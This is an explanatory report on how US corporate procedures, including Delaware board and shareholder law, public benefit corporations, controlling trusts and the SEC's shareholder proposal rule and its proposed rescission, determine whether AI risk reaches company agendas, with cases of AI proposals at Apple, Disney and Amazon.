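# How corporate procedures keep AI risk off shareholder and board agendas

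## How a question reaches a company's formal agenda

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are corporations, which make their largest decisions in a few formal bodies. Shareholders meet, usually once a year, to elect directors and vote on certain other matters. The board of directors runs the company or supervises the managers who do. Committees of directors handle parts of the board's work, such as audit or risk. At some AI companies, a nonprofit or a trust can choose directors.

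A company's formal agenda is the set of matters that a shareholder meeting, board, committee, or controlling nonprofit or trust must consider and record. An engineer's memo can circulate through a whole company without reaching it. Any of these bodies could take up a question about AI risk, such as whether to release a model that has failed a safety test or whether to publish how the company trains its systems on personal data. Procedure largely determines whether one of them does. Deliberation is binding if the company has to follow the body's decision, and advisory if it does not have to.

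US company law is mostly state law, and lawyers usually use Delaware law as the reference. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, does so because Delaware is a leading state for companies to incorporate in.

### What shareholders can decide

Shareholders provide the capital but do not run the business. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* makes the board responsible for managing the company or directing those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. Every other US state has an equivalent rule, according to the law textbook Open Casebook.

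Shareholders control who sits on the board. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires an annual meeting to elect directors, and if a company goes 13 months without one, any shareholder can ask a court to order it. Other "proper business" may come up at the same meeting. Between annual meetings, only the board or someone authorized by the company's own documents can call a special one, so a shareholder with a question about AI normally has one chance a year to raise it.

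Some shareholder votes are binding, including votes to elect or remove directors and to amend the bylaws, the company's internal rules. If shareholders adopt a bylaw that sets the vote required to elect a director, the board cannot later repeal it. Without such a bylaw, the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote.

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts to a vote of all shareholders. A resolution ordering the directors to do something may intrude on the board's power to manage the company and so be improper under state law, but a request does not have the same problem. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) quotes a note by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, that makes this distinction and assumes that requests are proper unless the company shows otherwise. Shareholders draft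 their proposals with this in mind, and the vast majority are advisory, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Atkins on Challenges to Non-Binding Shareholder Proposals & DE/TX Law*.

A board can ignore an advisory proposal even if it wins a majority. Attanayake (2026) reported in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that companies can still feel pressure to take such votes seriously. The same shareholders vote on the directors' seats the following year.

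To reach other shareholders, a proposal must appear in the proxy statement, the document a listed company sends out before the meeting to list the matters for a vote. Few investors attend in person; most vote by proxy, authorizing someone else to cast their votes. An SEC regulation, Rule 14a-8, sets out when a company must include a proposal and when it may leave one out, though the SEC (2026) proposed in September to rescind the rule.

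### The board and its committees

Section 141 gives no shareholder, employee or outsider a right to put an item before the board. The chair and the chief executive usually draw up the agenda, and directors learn about the business mainly from the managers they supervise. The law encourages this by fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. As a result, the board may never discuss a risk that managers leave out of their briefings, even if no one breaks a rule.

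By default, a majority of a board's directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can make a decision. If only five members of a nine-person board attend a meeting, three of them can bind the company. Directors can also act without meeting if they all agree in writing. An officer must record the proceedings, but companies seldom publish those records.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, legal obligations to put the company's and its shareholders' interests ahead of their own. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and requires good faith, which includes trying to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, and they breach it only through gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will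 not second-guess a decision that a majority without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

Fiduciary duty alone will not reliably put AI risk on a board's agenda, because much of that risk falls outside existing regulation. A board takes a legal risk when it ignores a hazard the law already covers, but probably not when it never discusses one that no statute mentions.

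A committee charter, the written mandate that sets out what a committee of directors must oversee, can put a question on the formal agenda. Delaware law allows a board to give a committee nearly all of its powers, even if the committee has only one director. The committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters, such as mergers, that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. If the charter doesn't mention AI, a committee with a duty to oversee "risk" in general may spend its time on currency exposure and lawsuits. The charter also determines whether the committee can make binding decisions, such as stopping a product release, or can only discuss them with management and give advice.

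### Founders, public purposes and bodies above the board

Delaware's default is one vote per share, but a company's certificate of incorporation can give some shares more. Companies with dual-class shares do this, generally so that the founders keep control after selling most of the stock. If a company has 100 shares and the founder owns ten of them with ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90. If the founder opposed a proposal and every other shareholder supported it, it would get 47 percent of the vote and fail.

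US stock exchanges call a listed company "controlled" when one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors, and they exempt it from several requirements on independent directors. Delaware law puts some checks on deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Such a deal is safe from challenge if it is fair, or if it is approved by either disinterested shareholders or the disinterested directors on a committee with the power to reject it. These checks apply only to transactions, so they do not cover a controlling founder's opinion about how quickly to release a model.

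A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit written into its certificate of incorporation. In principle, this gives AI risk a much better opening than ordinary company law does, but the duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors satisfy it with any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment might approve. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue. Shareholders can, if they hold at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a company valued at $100 billion, going public therefore lowers the required holding from $2 billion to $2 million. The company must also report to shareholders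 on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its own documents require it.

A nonprofit or a trust can control a company by holding a class of shares that elects directors. Section 141 permits this, and generally only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both rely on powers to choose directors. Such a power is binding on who sits on the board, but not on what those directors decide, because they owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders rather than to whoever appointed them. A certificate of incorporation can go further and transfer particular board powers to someone else.

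When a nonprofit controls a company, outsiders have even less access to the nonprofit's agenda than to the company's. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can file a shareholder proposal with it. Its directors choose what to discuss, subject to any requirements in its governing documents.

### Power over what gets decided

Political scientists argued about procedures of this kind in the 1960s. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by examining actual decisions to find out who got proposals adopted and who blocked them. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method covers only half of the subject, because people also exercise power by upholding values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from coming up. When they do this most successfully, there is no specific decision for a researcher to examine.

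A citizens' commission in New Haven had never vetoed the mayor's redevelopment plans, and Dahl thought it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. A corporate board that never overrules its chief executive is hard to interpret for the same reason. The board may be inattentive, or the chief executive may bring it only what it will accept.

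A second article by Bachrach and Baratz, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), defined "nondecision-making" as confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. They distinguished this from deciding not to act, because in a nondecision the question never comes up. In one of their examples, from a study of a small town, school administrators kept quiet about serious grievances because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that most of its leaders were not professionals.

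Bachrach and Baratz themselves raised the objection that nobody can observe something that did not happen. They answered that a researcher can observe the grievance and the rules that suppress it, even if the nondecision itself is invisible. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that no one, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done field research explicitly on nondecisions, and argued that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept confused covert control by particular people with a general bias in institutions that no one necessarily designed.

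Wolfinger's objection applies less to listed companies than to towns. A shareholder proposal has a date and an author, and a company that wants to leave one out has to give its reasons. Listed companies also publish their main committee charters and vote counts. In these cases both the grievance and the rule that stopped it are on record. The objection still applies fully to what happens inside the boardroom and to questions that people never raised because they expected to lose.

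Debnam's point is a good reason to separate effect from intent. A class of shares that elects directors allows a founder to disregard investors who ask for reports on AI safety, or a trust to disregard investors who want to cut the safety budget. In both cases the documents show that these investors cannot force a decision. Showing why someone chose the arrangement requires separate evidence, such as correspondence, testimony, or a stated reason that fits what the person later did. Bachrach and Baratz thought that observers could infer intent from behavior, as courts do, but they also accepted that dominant people may be unaware of their dominance because nobody has seriously challenged it.

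### The case for a short agenda

Companies have reasons, some of them good, for limiting what their formal bodies must consider. Directors have access to information that shareholders lack, and their time for each decision is limited. The State of Delaware argues that rational shareholders would not want directors to fear that a court will later treat an honest but risky choice as carelessness. All shareholders also pay for the work that managers and lawyers must do on each proposal, though the person who filed it may own very little stock and have a frivolous point to make. Confidentiality is a serious matter in AI, because a company that explains a model's weaknesses to a shareholder meeting also reveals them to competitors and to people who would like to exploit them.

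Investors who file proposals answer that the alternative would let managers choose which questions they face. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* reported that the group Freedom to Invest made this objection to the SEC's plan, and that no US state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals.

Companies' reasons for keeping a question off the agenda are stronger for some bodies than for others. Confidentiality is a sound reason not to debate a model's vulnerabilities in front of thousands of shareholders, but it is not a reason to keep them from a board committee that meets in private. Deferring to directors' judgment makes sense only if the directors have considered the question. Cost and the risk of frivolous proposals justify some screening, but they do not settle who should do it or whether anyone should review the decisions.

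### Four possible outcomes

When someone raises a question about AI risk at a company, one of four things can follow.

- The question never reaches a formal body. Someone files a proposal or gives an internal warning, and a rule, a charter or a person with authority stops it before any body has to consider it. There must be evidence that somebody raised it, because otherwise every topic that a board has never discussed would count.
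- It reaches a formal body and loses. A vote count usually shows this. At a company with dual-class shares the count among independent shareholders matters as well, since it can show whether the proposal was unpopular or the share structure defeated it.
- It reaches a formal body and changes a decision. This is the hardest to establish. A company may defeat a proposal and then do part of what it asked for, either because of the vote or for reasons of its own, so the claim needs a document or a participant connecting the two.
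- Outsiders cannot tell from the public record. With boards and committees this is common, and it is not evidence of neglect: a committee with private minutes may have argued about AI risk for hours or never mentioned it.

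## The SEC's shareholder proposal rule and the end of staff review

The SEC adopted Rule 14a-8 in 1942, and for decades its staff settled most disputes about whether a company had to print a shareholder's proposal. As of December 2026, the rule is still in force, but the staff no longer settle these disputes and the SEC has proposed to abolish the rule.

### From submission to ballot

The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* requires a shareholder filing a proposal to have continuously held at least $2,000 of voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Before amendments in 2020, holding $2,000 or 1 percent of the stock for one year was enough, according to an SEC guide. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach a threshold. An investor who buys into an AI company on the day it lists must therefore wait at least a year to file a proposal. The rule generally does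 not apply to privately held companies.

Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, in no more than 500 words including the supporting argument. The proponent (the shareholder who files) must promise to keep the stock until the meeting, offer times to discuss the proposal with the company, and attend the meeting or send a representative. If nobody presents the proposal and the proponent has no good excuse, the company may exclude everything the proponent files for the next two calendar years.

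Suppose a company dated last year's proxy statement April 10, 2026, and plans to file the next one on April 10, 2027. Shareholders must get their proposals to the company by December 11, 2026, 120 days before the anniversary. If the company wants to leave one out, it must file its reasons with the SEC by January 20, at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, and send the proponent a copy. If the problem is a defect in the paperwork, the company must first notify the proponent within 14 days of receiving the proposal and allow 14 days to fix it. The company has the burden of showing that it may exclude a proposal. If it cannot, it prints the proposal in the proxy statement, usually with its own argument for voting no.

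Until November 2025, a company's notice normally also served as a request for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the company leaves the proposal out. The proponent could write in to disagree. These letters did not bind a court, and the SEC has said since 1976 that its staff need not answer, but companies and investors mostly accepted the result. The staff also sometimes mediated. In *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*, a Cleary Gottlieb memorandum, Grannis, Mainoo and colleagues (2026) recalled that the staff sometimes suggested rewording a vague proposal instead of letting the company drop it.

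### The main grounds for exclusion

The rule lists 13 substantive grounds on which a company may exclude a proposal. Some rarely matter for AI, such as the one covering proposals about the size of a dividend. Others could apply to a carelessly drafted AI proposal, such as one that is materially false or misleading, questions the competence of a director standing for election, or substantially duplicates an earlier proposal that will be on the same ballot.

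The ground "improper under state law" covers proposals that are not a proper subject for shareholders under the law of the state where the company is incorporated. In an October 2025 speech, SEC chairman Paul Atkins questioned the rule's presumption that advisory proposals are proper. The law firm Fenwick pointed out that Delaware's corporate statute does not expressly provide for advisory proposals, though lawyers had long assumed they were proper. If Delaware law gives shareholders no right to make them, companies incorporated there could exclude nearly every AI proposal.

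A company may also exclude a proposal that it has "already substantially implemented". This is an obvious argument for AI companies to make, because most of them publish principles or safety reports of some kind. If shareholders request a report on how the board oversees AI risk, and the company already has a web page on responsible AI, the dispute is about whether the page provides what they requested. In 2022 the SEC proposed to allow this exclusion only when the company had already implemented the proposal's essential elements. *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SEC withdrew this plan on June 12, 2025, along with 13 other proposed rules from the previous chairman's term.

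The resubmission ground lets a company exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on substantially the same matter in the past five calendar years, most recently within the past three, and support was too low. Support in the latest vote must have been below 5 percent of votes cast if shareholders have voted once, below 15 percent if twice, or below 25 percent if three or more times. Before 2020 these thresholds were 3, 6 and 10 percent.

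The thresholds rise quickly enough to block a proposal that is gaining support. If an AI proposal wins 12 percent in 2026 and 14 percent in 2027, the company can keep the subject off the ballot for the next three years. Because the thresholds are percentages of votes, not of shareholders, a founder with high-vote shares can also keep a proposal below them.

### Ordinary business and AI risk

The ground for exclusion that matters most for AI allows a company to exclude a proposal that "deals with a matter relating to the ...". Read literally, this would cover almost anything an AI company does, since deciding which models to train and when to release them is part of its ordinary business.

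Disputes about this ground center on two qualifications that do not appear in the rule's text. The SEC set them out in *Amendments to Rules on Shareholder Proposals*, the 1998 release that accompanied the rule's current format. The first is an exception for proposals that focus on a sufficiently significant social policy issue, because such an issue goes beyond day-to-day management. The second, on micromanagement, lets a company exclude a proposal even on a significant issue if it probes too deeply into complex matters, for example by demanding intricate detail or imposing a particular method or deadline.

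A shareholder proposal might ask a software company to report each year on the risks of the AI systems it builds. The company would argue that choosing technologies and developing products are management's job. The proponent would answer that AI risk is a significant policy issue, and that a report leaves those choices with management. If the proposal instead asked the company to release no model until a named laboratory had run a specified set of tests, the policy issue would be the same and arguably more urgent, but the micromanagement objection would be much stronger.

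A shareholder proposal that orders the board to act may be improper under state law, and one that makes a precise request may count as micromanagement, so the safest proposal to file is a general request for a report. Shareholders are therefore much more likely to vote on whether a company should describe its safety testing than on whether it should delay a release.

The staff have twice changed how they apply the significant policy exception. Before November 2021, they considered whether an issue was significant to the particular company. That month they issued Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14L, which replaced this test with whether the issue had a broad impact on society. They also said that a request for detail or a timetable would not automatically count as micromanagement. In February 2025 the staff rescinded that bulletin and issued No. 14M, which restored the company-specific test and a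 stricter approach to micromanagement. The change came in the middle of a proxy season, and the staff let companies raise new arguments based on it after the normal deadline. *The Fortunate Demise of SEC Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14L* (2025), an article in a Fordham law journal, welcomed the reversal.

Under the 2021 test, a proponent at almost any company could use the exception for an AI proposal, because it is hard to deny that AI has a broad impact on society. The 2025 test should hurt proponents mainly at companies that use AI without depending on it, such as a restaurant chain with an automated ordering system. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI would struggle to argue that AI's risks are insignificant to its business, but it can still argue that a proposal micromanages the company. Apple and Amazon have both tried to keep AI proposals off their ballots.

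### The staff stop answering

On November 17, 2025, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, whose staff wrote the no-action letters, announced that it would stop giving its views on most exclusions for the season from October 2025 to September 2026. The one exception was for requests based on the "improper under state law" ground. *SEC Staff Narrows Review of Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests*, a memorandum by Goldberg, Hooper and other lawyers at Cooley, lists the staff's reasons: the recent government shutdown, a backlog of other filings and the large body of existing guidance.

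A company could still get a letter of no objection if it stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal. The staff would reply that they were relying only on that statement, and they would not check whether the basis was sound. The staff also told companies that earlier letters rejecting similar arguments did not bind them. A company that had lost an argument about an AI proposal under the old system could therefore make the same argument again and receive a letter of no objection.

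Large investors protested the change. Mahoney (2026), in *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals*, wrote for the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members hold about $5 trillion. The council accepted that the SEC was short of time and staff but worried that the change could weaken a right that had improved corporate governance for decades. Sisson and Neervoort, in *Letter in Response to SEC Changes*, raised similar concerns for the International Corporate Governance Network, a global investor group.

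Seventeen state and city officials, 12 of them state treasurers, wrote to Atkins on December 3, 2025. In the Illinois State Treasurer's *Joint Letter to SEC Chair Paul Atkins November 2025* (2025), they objected that the SEC was making major changes without formal rulemaking or public comment, and that Atkins was encouraging companies to rely on an untested theory of state law. They also predicted that investors who lost this channel would turn to more hostile ones, such as campaigns against directors. The signatories included the treasurer of Delaware, whose law would decide many of these disputes if the SEC withdrew.

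On August 14, 2026, the Division stopped answering requests altogether, including those based on state law, and stopped issuing letters of no objection. The change took effect immediately and has no end date. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* says the staff wanted to concentrate on reviewing companies' securities filings, some of which the law requires them to review. It also says that no company used the state-law exception during the season. Atkins's theory about advisory proposals therefore went untested, even though the staff had been willing to answer requests based on it.

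Companies must still file a notice with their reasons for excluding a proposal, but they no longer have to persuade anyone before the proxy statement goes out.

### Exclusions and lawsuits in the 2025–26 season

Companies did not exclude more proposals overall once the staff stopped checking, although many investors had expected them to exclude proposals freely. They excluded about 22 percent in the 2025–26 season, compared with 24 percent the season before, according to the advisory firm Alliance Advisors. Diamond, Donahue and Young, lawyers at Paul Hastings, cited these figures in *SEC Staff Will No Longer Issue No-Action Guidance* (2026) and concluded that the market could police itself. They offered several possible explanations, including that companies are cautious, that they fear lawsuits, and that most proposals do not meet the criteria for exclusion.

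In July 2026, Atkins went further and said the staff's involvement was unnecessary because the season "did not create the chaos that many feared", the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, he compared the change to removing training wheels.

The figures are good evidence that companies did not rush to exclude proposals, but weaker evidence that staff review made no difference, because a steady total can hide changes in which proposals companies exclude. Some may have left out proposals that the staff would have made them print, while others may have printed proposals that they could safely have excluded. Goldberg and colleagues had expected some of the latter, because companies without a no-action letter might prefer an advisory vote they would probably win to a lawsuit that could disrupt the annual meeting. Companies also knew that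 the arrangement was temporary and that the SEC was watching the results. The rate covers proposals on every subject, so it does not show what happened to those about AI.

Proponents filed six lawsuits over exclusions. Grannis and colleagues reported that one court ordered the company to include the proposal, two refused to intervene, and the other three cases settled before a ruling. The three rulings were on preliminary injunctions, which are emergency orders a judge can make before a full trial. In one case the court suggested that the two sides could have fixed a vague proposal by rewording it, as the staff used to recommend.

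Atkins correctly noted, according to the trade publication ESG Dive, that the six suits represented a small fraction of the exclusions. The other proponents may still have thought their exclusions were unlawful. A shareholder could contest a no-action request with little more than a letter. Few people with $2,000 of stock will pay for a federal lawsuit to get an advisory vote, especially when the case must be resolved before the proxy statement is printed. Suing is realistic mainly for pension funds and organized investor groups.

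Investors can also punish a company for excluding a proposal by campaigning against its directors, and some threatened to oppose a company's whole slate. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise large investors how to vote, have warned that a poorly justified exclusion could lead them to recommend voting against directors, though Institutional Shareholder Services said it would do so only rarely. This pressure is likely to be weakest where a founder controls the election of directors.

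The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, and As You Sow, a nonprofit that often files shareholder proposals, sued the SEC in federal court in Washington in March 2026. They argue that the November 2025 policy was in substance a new rule, which the SEC could not lawfully adopt without notice and public comment. The August announcement complicates their case because the staff have already stopped writing the letters of no objection that the judge could strike down.

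The SEC's withdrawal also puts the public record of exclusions at risk. During the 2025–26 season, the SEC posted companies' exclusion notices online whether or not its staff replied. Grannis and colleagues noted that the SEC did not commit to continuing this in its August announcement. Without the notices, researchers would find it much harder to learn which AI proposals companies had excluded and why.

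### The proposal to rescind the rule

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the SEC chairman to consider revising or rescinding rules on shareholder proposals. The order criticized proxy advisers for supporting proposals on racial equity audits and greenhouse gas emissions, the Pulitzer Center reported. On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely.

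The SEC's main argument is that it lacks the legal authority to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act lets it regulate how companies solicit proxies to protect investors, but the SEC now says that the subjects of votes are a matter for state law. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) says that Congress never authorized the SEC to make such decisions, and that adjusting the ownership thresholds or the ordinary-business test would only keep it making them. He denied that the plan was meant to silence shareholders, who could still make proposals where state law or a company's own documents allow it.

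The SEC also gives policy reasons in its fact sheet *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It says that many of the original justifications for the rule have not held up in practice or are less compelling today, and that a federal rule has discouraged states and companies from developing their own arrangements. Atkins expects states to compete for companies by offering sensible frameworks.

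The history of the ordinary-business ground partly supports the SEC's complaint. Between 2021 and 2025, the same AI proposal could gain or lose protection when the staff revised a bulletin, even though the statute and the rule had not changed. Malinconico, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed rescission as a way to end these swings between administrations. Rescission would also last longer than another bulletin if a court accepted the argument that the SEC never had this authority, because a later Commission could not then restore the rule without help from Congress.

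No state requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, so state law cannot yet replace the SEC's rule. Texas has moved toward limiting proposals. A company's bylaws could require publication, but boards can often amend bylaws without a shareholder vote. Shareholders could try to pass such a bylaw themselves, but they would probably have to pay for their own proxy campaign, because without the rule the company would not have to publish that proposal either.

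### Votes on proposals that the company leaves out

Shareholders can already bypass Rule 14a-8 by giving notice under the company's bylaws that they will raise a matter at the meeting, then sending other shareholders their own proxy materials. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, did this with five proposals at the mining company Warrior Met Coal and reportedly spent only $15,000 on soliciting votes, according to a white paper by the law firm Jones Day. Jones Day warned that most such bylaws have no ownership threshold, so the holder of a single share could in theory submit any number of proposals.

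The SEC expects more of these campaigns if it rescinds Rule 14a-8, and it has proposed to change Rule 14a-4(c) in response. Rule 14a-4(c) governs discretionary authority, a company's power to vote the proxies it has collected on matters its proxy card does not mention. Currently, a company loses this power over a proposal if the proponent gives notice in time and solicits the holders of enough shares.

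Suppose, for example, that investors send out their own card for an AI proposal and collect 20 million votes in favor. Holders of another 60 million votes return the company's card, which leaves the proposal out. If the company cannot use those 60 million votes, the proposal could pass by 20 million to zero. This gives the company a strong reason to print the proposal on its own card, so that the company's supporters can vote no.

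The amendment would remove that reason. Under the conditions set out in WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the company would have to briefly describe the proposal and disclose how it planned to vote in its proxy statement, refer to this on the proxy card, and provide a box that shareholders could check to withhold their votes. If holders of 10 million of the 60 million votes in the example checked the box, the company could defeat the AI proposal by casting the remaining 50 million against it.

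Atkins presents this as a gain for individual shareholders, who currently cannot opt out when a company has discretionary authority. But most people will not check a box about a proposal the card does not let them vote on, and the company would treat an unchecked box as permission. One box would cover every omitted proposal, so a shareholder who cared about AI but disliked the other proposals could not opt out on the AI proposal alone. Checking the box would not count as a vote in favor of any proposal. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists two alternatives that would address some of these objections: reversing the default and requiring a separate box for each proposal.

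A companion proposal would abolish the public notices that investors file with the SEC when they write to other shareholders about a vote. Large investors must sometimes file these notices, and smaller ones used to file them voluntarily to publicize their case. The SEC says investors abused the voluntary notices. Investors could still publish their arguments elsewhere, but other shareholders would not find them alongside the company's own filings.

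### Costs, benefits and the state of the rulemaking

The SEC estimates that rescission would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, which implies about 800 proposals. It puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026), a set of talking points by a veteran shareholder activist who opposes rescission, collects evidence that investors submitted to fill this gap. In a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, a company's stock rose about 1.3 percent more than expected when shareholders passed a governance proposal. SEC staff had found that stocks rose about half a percent more than expected when companies faced proposals for "proxy access", which lets shareholders put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot.

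These results are a good answer to the claim that proposals only cost money. For a company worth $100 billion, a gain of 1.3 percent is $1.3 billion, far more than the SEC's estimate of the whole market's savings. But the results concern shareholders' rights and director elections, and the first result depends on proposals that passed, so they do not show that requesting a report on AI risk raises a company's value, particularly if the proposal fails. The case for AI proposals depends more on the argument that they alert other investors and the board to a danger early, a benefit that is much harder to measure.

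Public officials who manage pension money have made that argument. Illinois treasurer Michael Frerichs said in July 2026 that weakening the rule would leave the underlying risks in place and make them harder for investors to raise before they became expensive, according to *Event Reports* (2026). New York State comptroller Thomas DiNapoli has asked companies to keep accepting proposals voluntarily if the rule ends, according to *DiNapoli urges companies to preserve shareholder proposals if SEC ends federal rule* (2026). Some companies may agree because an advisory vote is usually less trouble than a campaign against their directors, but those that most want to avoid questions about AI have the least reason to accept proposals voluntarily.

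The comment period closed on November 20, and by December 1 the SEC had not taken its final vote. McRitchie thought the vote could come before the main season of annual meetings in spring 2027, and urged Congress to press for a transition in which the current rule would cover proposals that shareholders had already submitted. Opponents are likely to sue. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts thought litigation could pause the rescission, and that some investors feared a "race to the bottom" as states competed to attract companies. Many shareholders must file in November and December for the spring meetings, before they know whether the rule will still exist when the company prints its ballot.

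## AI proposals that Apple and Amazon tried to exclude

Apple tried to leave an AI proposal off its 2024 ballot, and Amazon tried to leave another off its 2025 ballot. SEC staff still ruled on exclusions then, and they refused both companies. When Amazon excluded a different AI proposal in 2026, the staff no longer checked companies' reasons.

### Apple and the AFL-CIO

In September 2023, the AFL-CIO's index funds asked Apple to publish a report on how it used AI, along with any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple could omit anything proprietary or privileged. Rinkerman (2025), in *AI Proxy Wars*, lists the concerns behind the request: discrimination in personnel decisions, mass layoffs, privacy violations, and fake media that could mislead voters. According to Reuters' *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI*, the AFL-CIO also opposed training AI on copyrighted works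 or performers' voices without consent and payment.

In October, Apple asked the SEC staff to agree that the proposal dealt with ordinary business. In a letter later published by the SEC (2024), Apple's lawyer, Ronald Mueller of Gibson Dunn, argued that AI was integral to virtually every Apple product, so a report on its use could cover almost everything the company did, from product research to saving energy in its buildings. He also argued that AI was simply a choice of technology. The staff had previously let a utility exclude a proposal about smart meters and a railroad exclude one about converting its fleet to fuel cells. To show that companies had used AI for decades, he cited announcements from the 1980s, including one in which Apple's chief executive at the time praised it.

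Mueller added that business ethics and managing the workforce were management's job whether or not AI was involved, and that requiring such an extensive report would micromanage the company. His objection to the breadth was fair, because a report on every use of AI at Apple would be either enormous or vague. But by arguing that AI was central to Apple's business, he also made it sound important enough for shareholders to vote on.

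On January 3, 2024, the SEC staff refused to let Apple exclude the proposal. They wrote that it "transcends ordinary business matters" and did not micromanage Apple, and gave no further explanation. They were applying the 2021 guidance, under which an issue's broad effect on society was enough to keep a proposal from being excluded as ordinary business. In 2025 the staff replaced that test with one based on the issue's significance to the particular company. Apple might not have done better under the new test, since its own lawyer had called AI fundamental to its products.

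The proposal received 37.5 percent of the vote at Apple's annual meeting in February 2024. Hudson (2024), in *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks*, described this as unusual momentum for a relatively new kind of proposal. At Microsoft, about 21 percent of investors had supported a request for a report on AI risks. Apple's proposal failed, and it would not have been binding if it had passed. But if the staff had let Apple exclude the proposal, there would have been no vote, and the board and other investors would not have learned how much support it had.

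Rinkerman doubts that such a report would reveal much, because a company can treat most details of its AI systems as trade secrets. This is a good objection to general requests, which are the least likely to be excluded. Apple could have complied fully by publishing a few pages of principles and a description of publicly known uses.

### Agreements that avoid a vote

The AFL-CIO filed a similar proposal at Disney, asking the company to report on the board's role in overseeing AI. Disney also tried to exclude the proposal, and the SEC staff refused to allow it. Brandon Rees, deputy director of the federation's office of investment, said the two refusals could lead to agreements, Reuters reported. By April 2024, the federation had withdrawn its proposals at Disney and Comcast because both companies had agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to Hudson.

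Companies often negotiate first. Rinkerman explains that a company may try to persuade the shareholder to withdraw the proposal before going to the SEC, and can resume talks if the staff refuse to let it exclude the proposal. A refusal strengthens the shareholder's position because the company can then avoid a vote only by making a deal. The events at Disney fit this account, though Disney might have settled anyway.

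Vote counts alone understate what filing a proposal can achieve. The AFL-CIO got two companies to promise disclosure without a vote, while 37.5 percent support at Apple did not oblige the company to do anything. But under a private agreement, the company and the proponent decide what counts as enough disclosure, and other shareholders have no say.

Shareholders may withdraw a proposal even when the company has conceded nothing. The Capuchins, a Catholic religious order, withdrew a 2025 proposal at Amazon after the company filed a notice against it. In the notice, published by the SEC (2025), Amazon said that the proponents had not met the share-ownership requirements and that the proposal micromanaged the company. The Capuchins may have withdrawn it because they expected to lose.

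### Amazon's twelve notices in 2025

Amazon filed twelve exclusion notices in 2025, compared with two from Meta and one from Alphabet, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). SEC staff accepted five of Amazon's notices, proponents withdrew three of the proposals, and the other four went to a vote.

At least one of the twelve concerned AI. Emily Cunningham and two other shareholders asked Amazon to explain how it would meet its climate commitments, given the energy demand from AI and the data centers it planned to build. Mueller, who also represented Amazon, argued that this was micromanagement. The request was a single sentence, but his letter numbered six questions and six concerns in the supporting statement and listed information that Amazon might need to address them, such as the fuel source for each new data center and construction timelines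 for nuclear reactors (SEC, 2025). He also pointed out that Amazon already published a great deal about its emissions.

This is an effective way to argue micromanagement, because almost any supporting statement contains details that a lawyer can turn into demands. The staff rejected the argument on April 4, 2025, so this AI proposal survived even though they had already adopted a stricter approach to micromanagement that favored companies.

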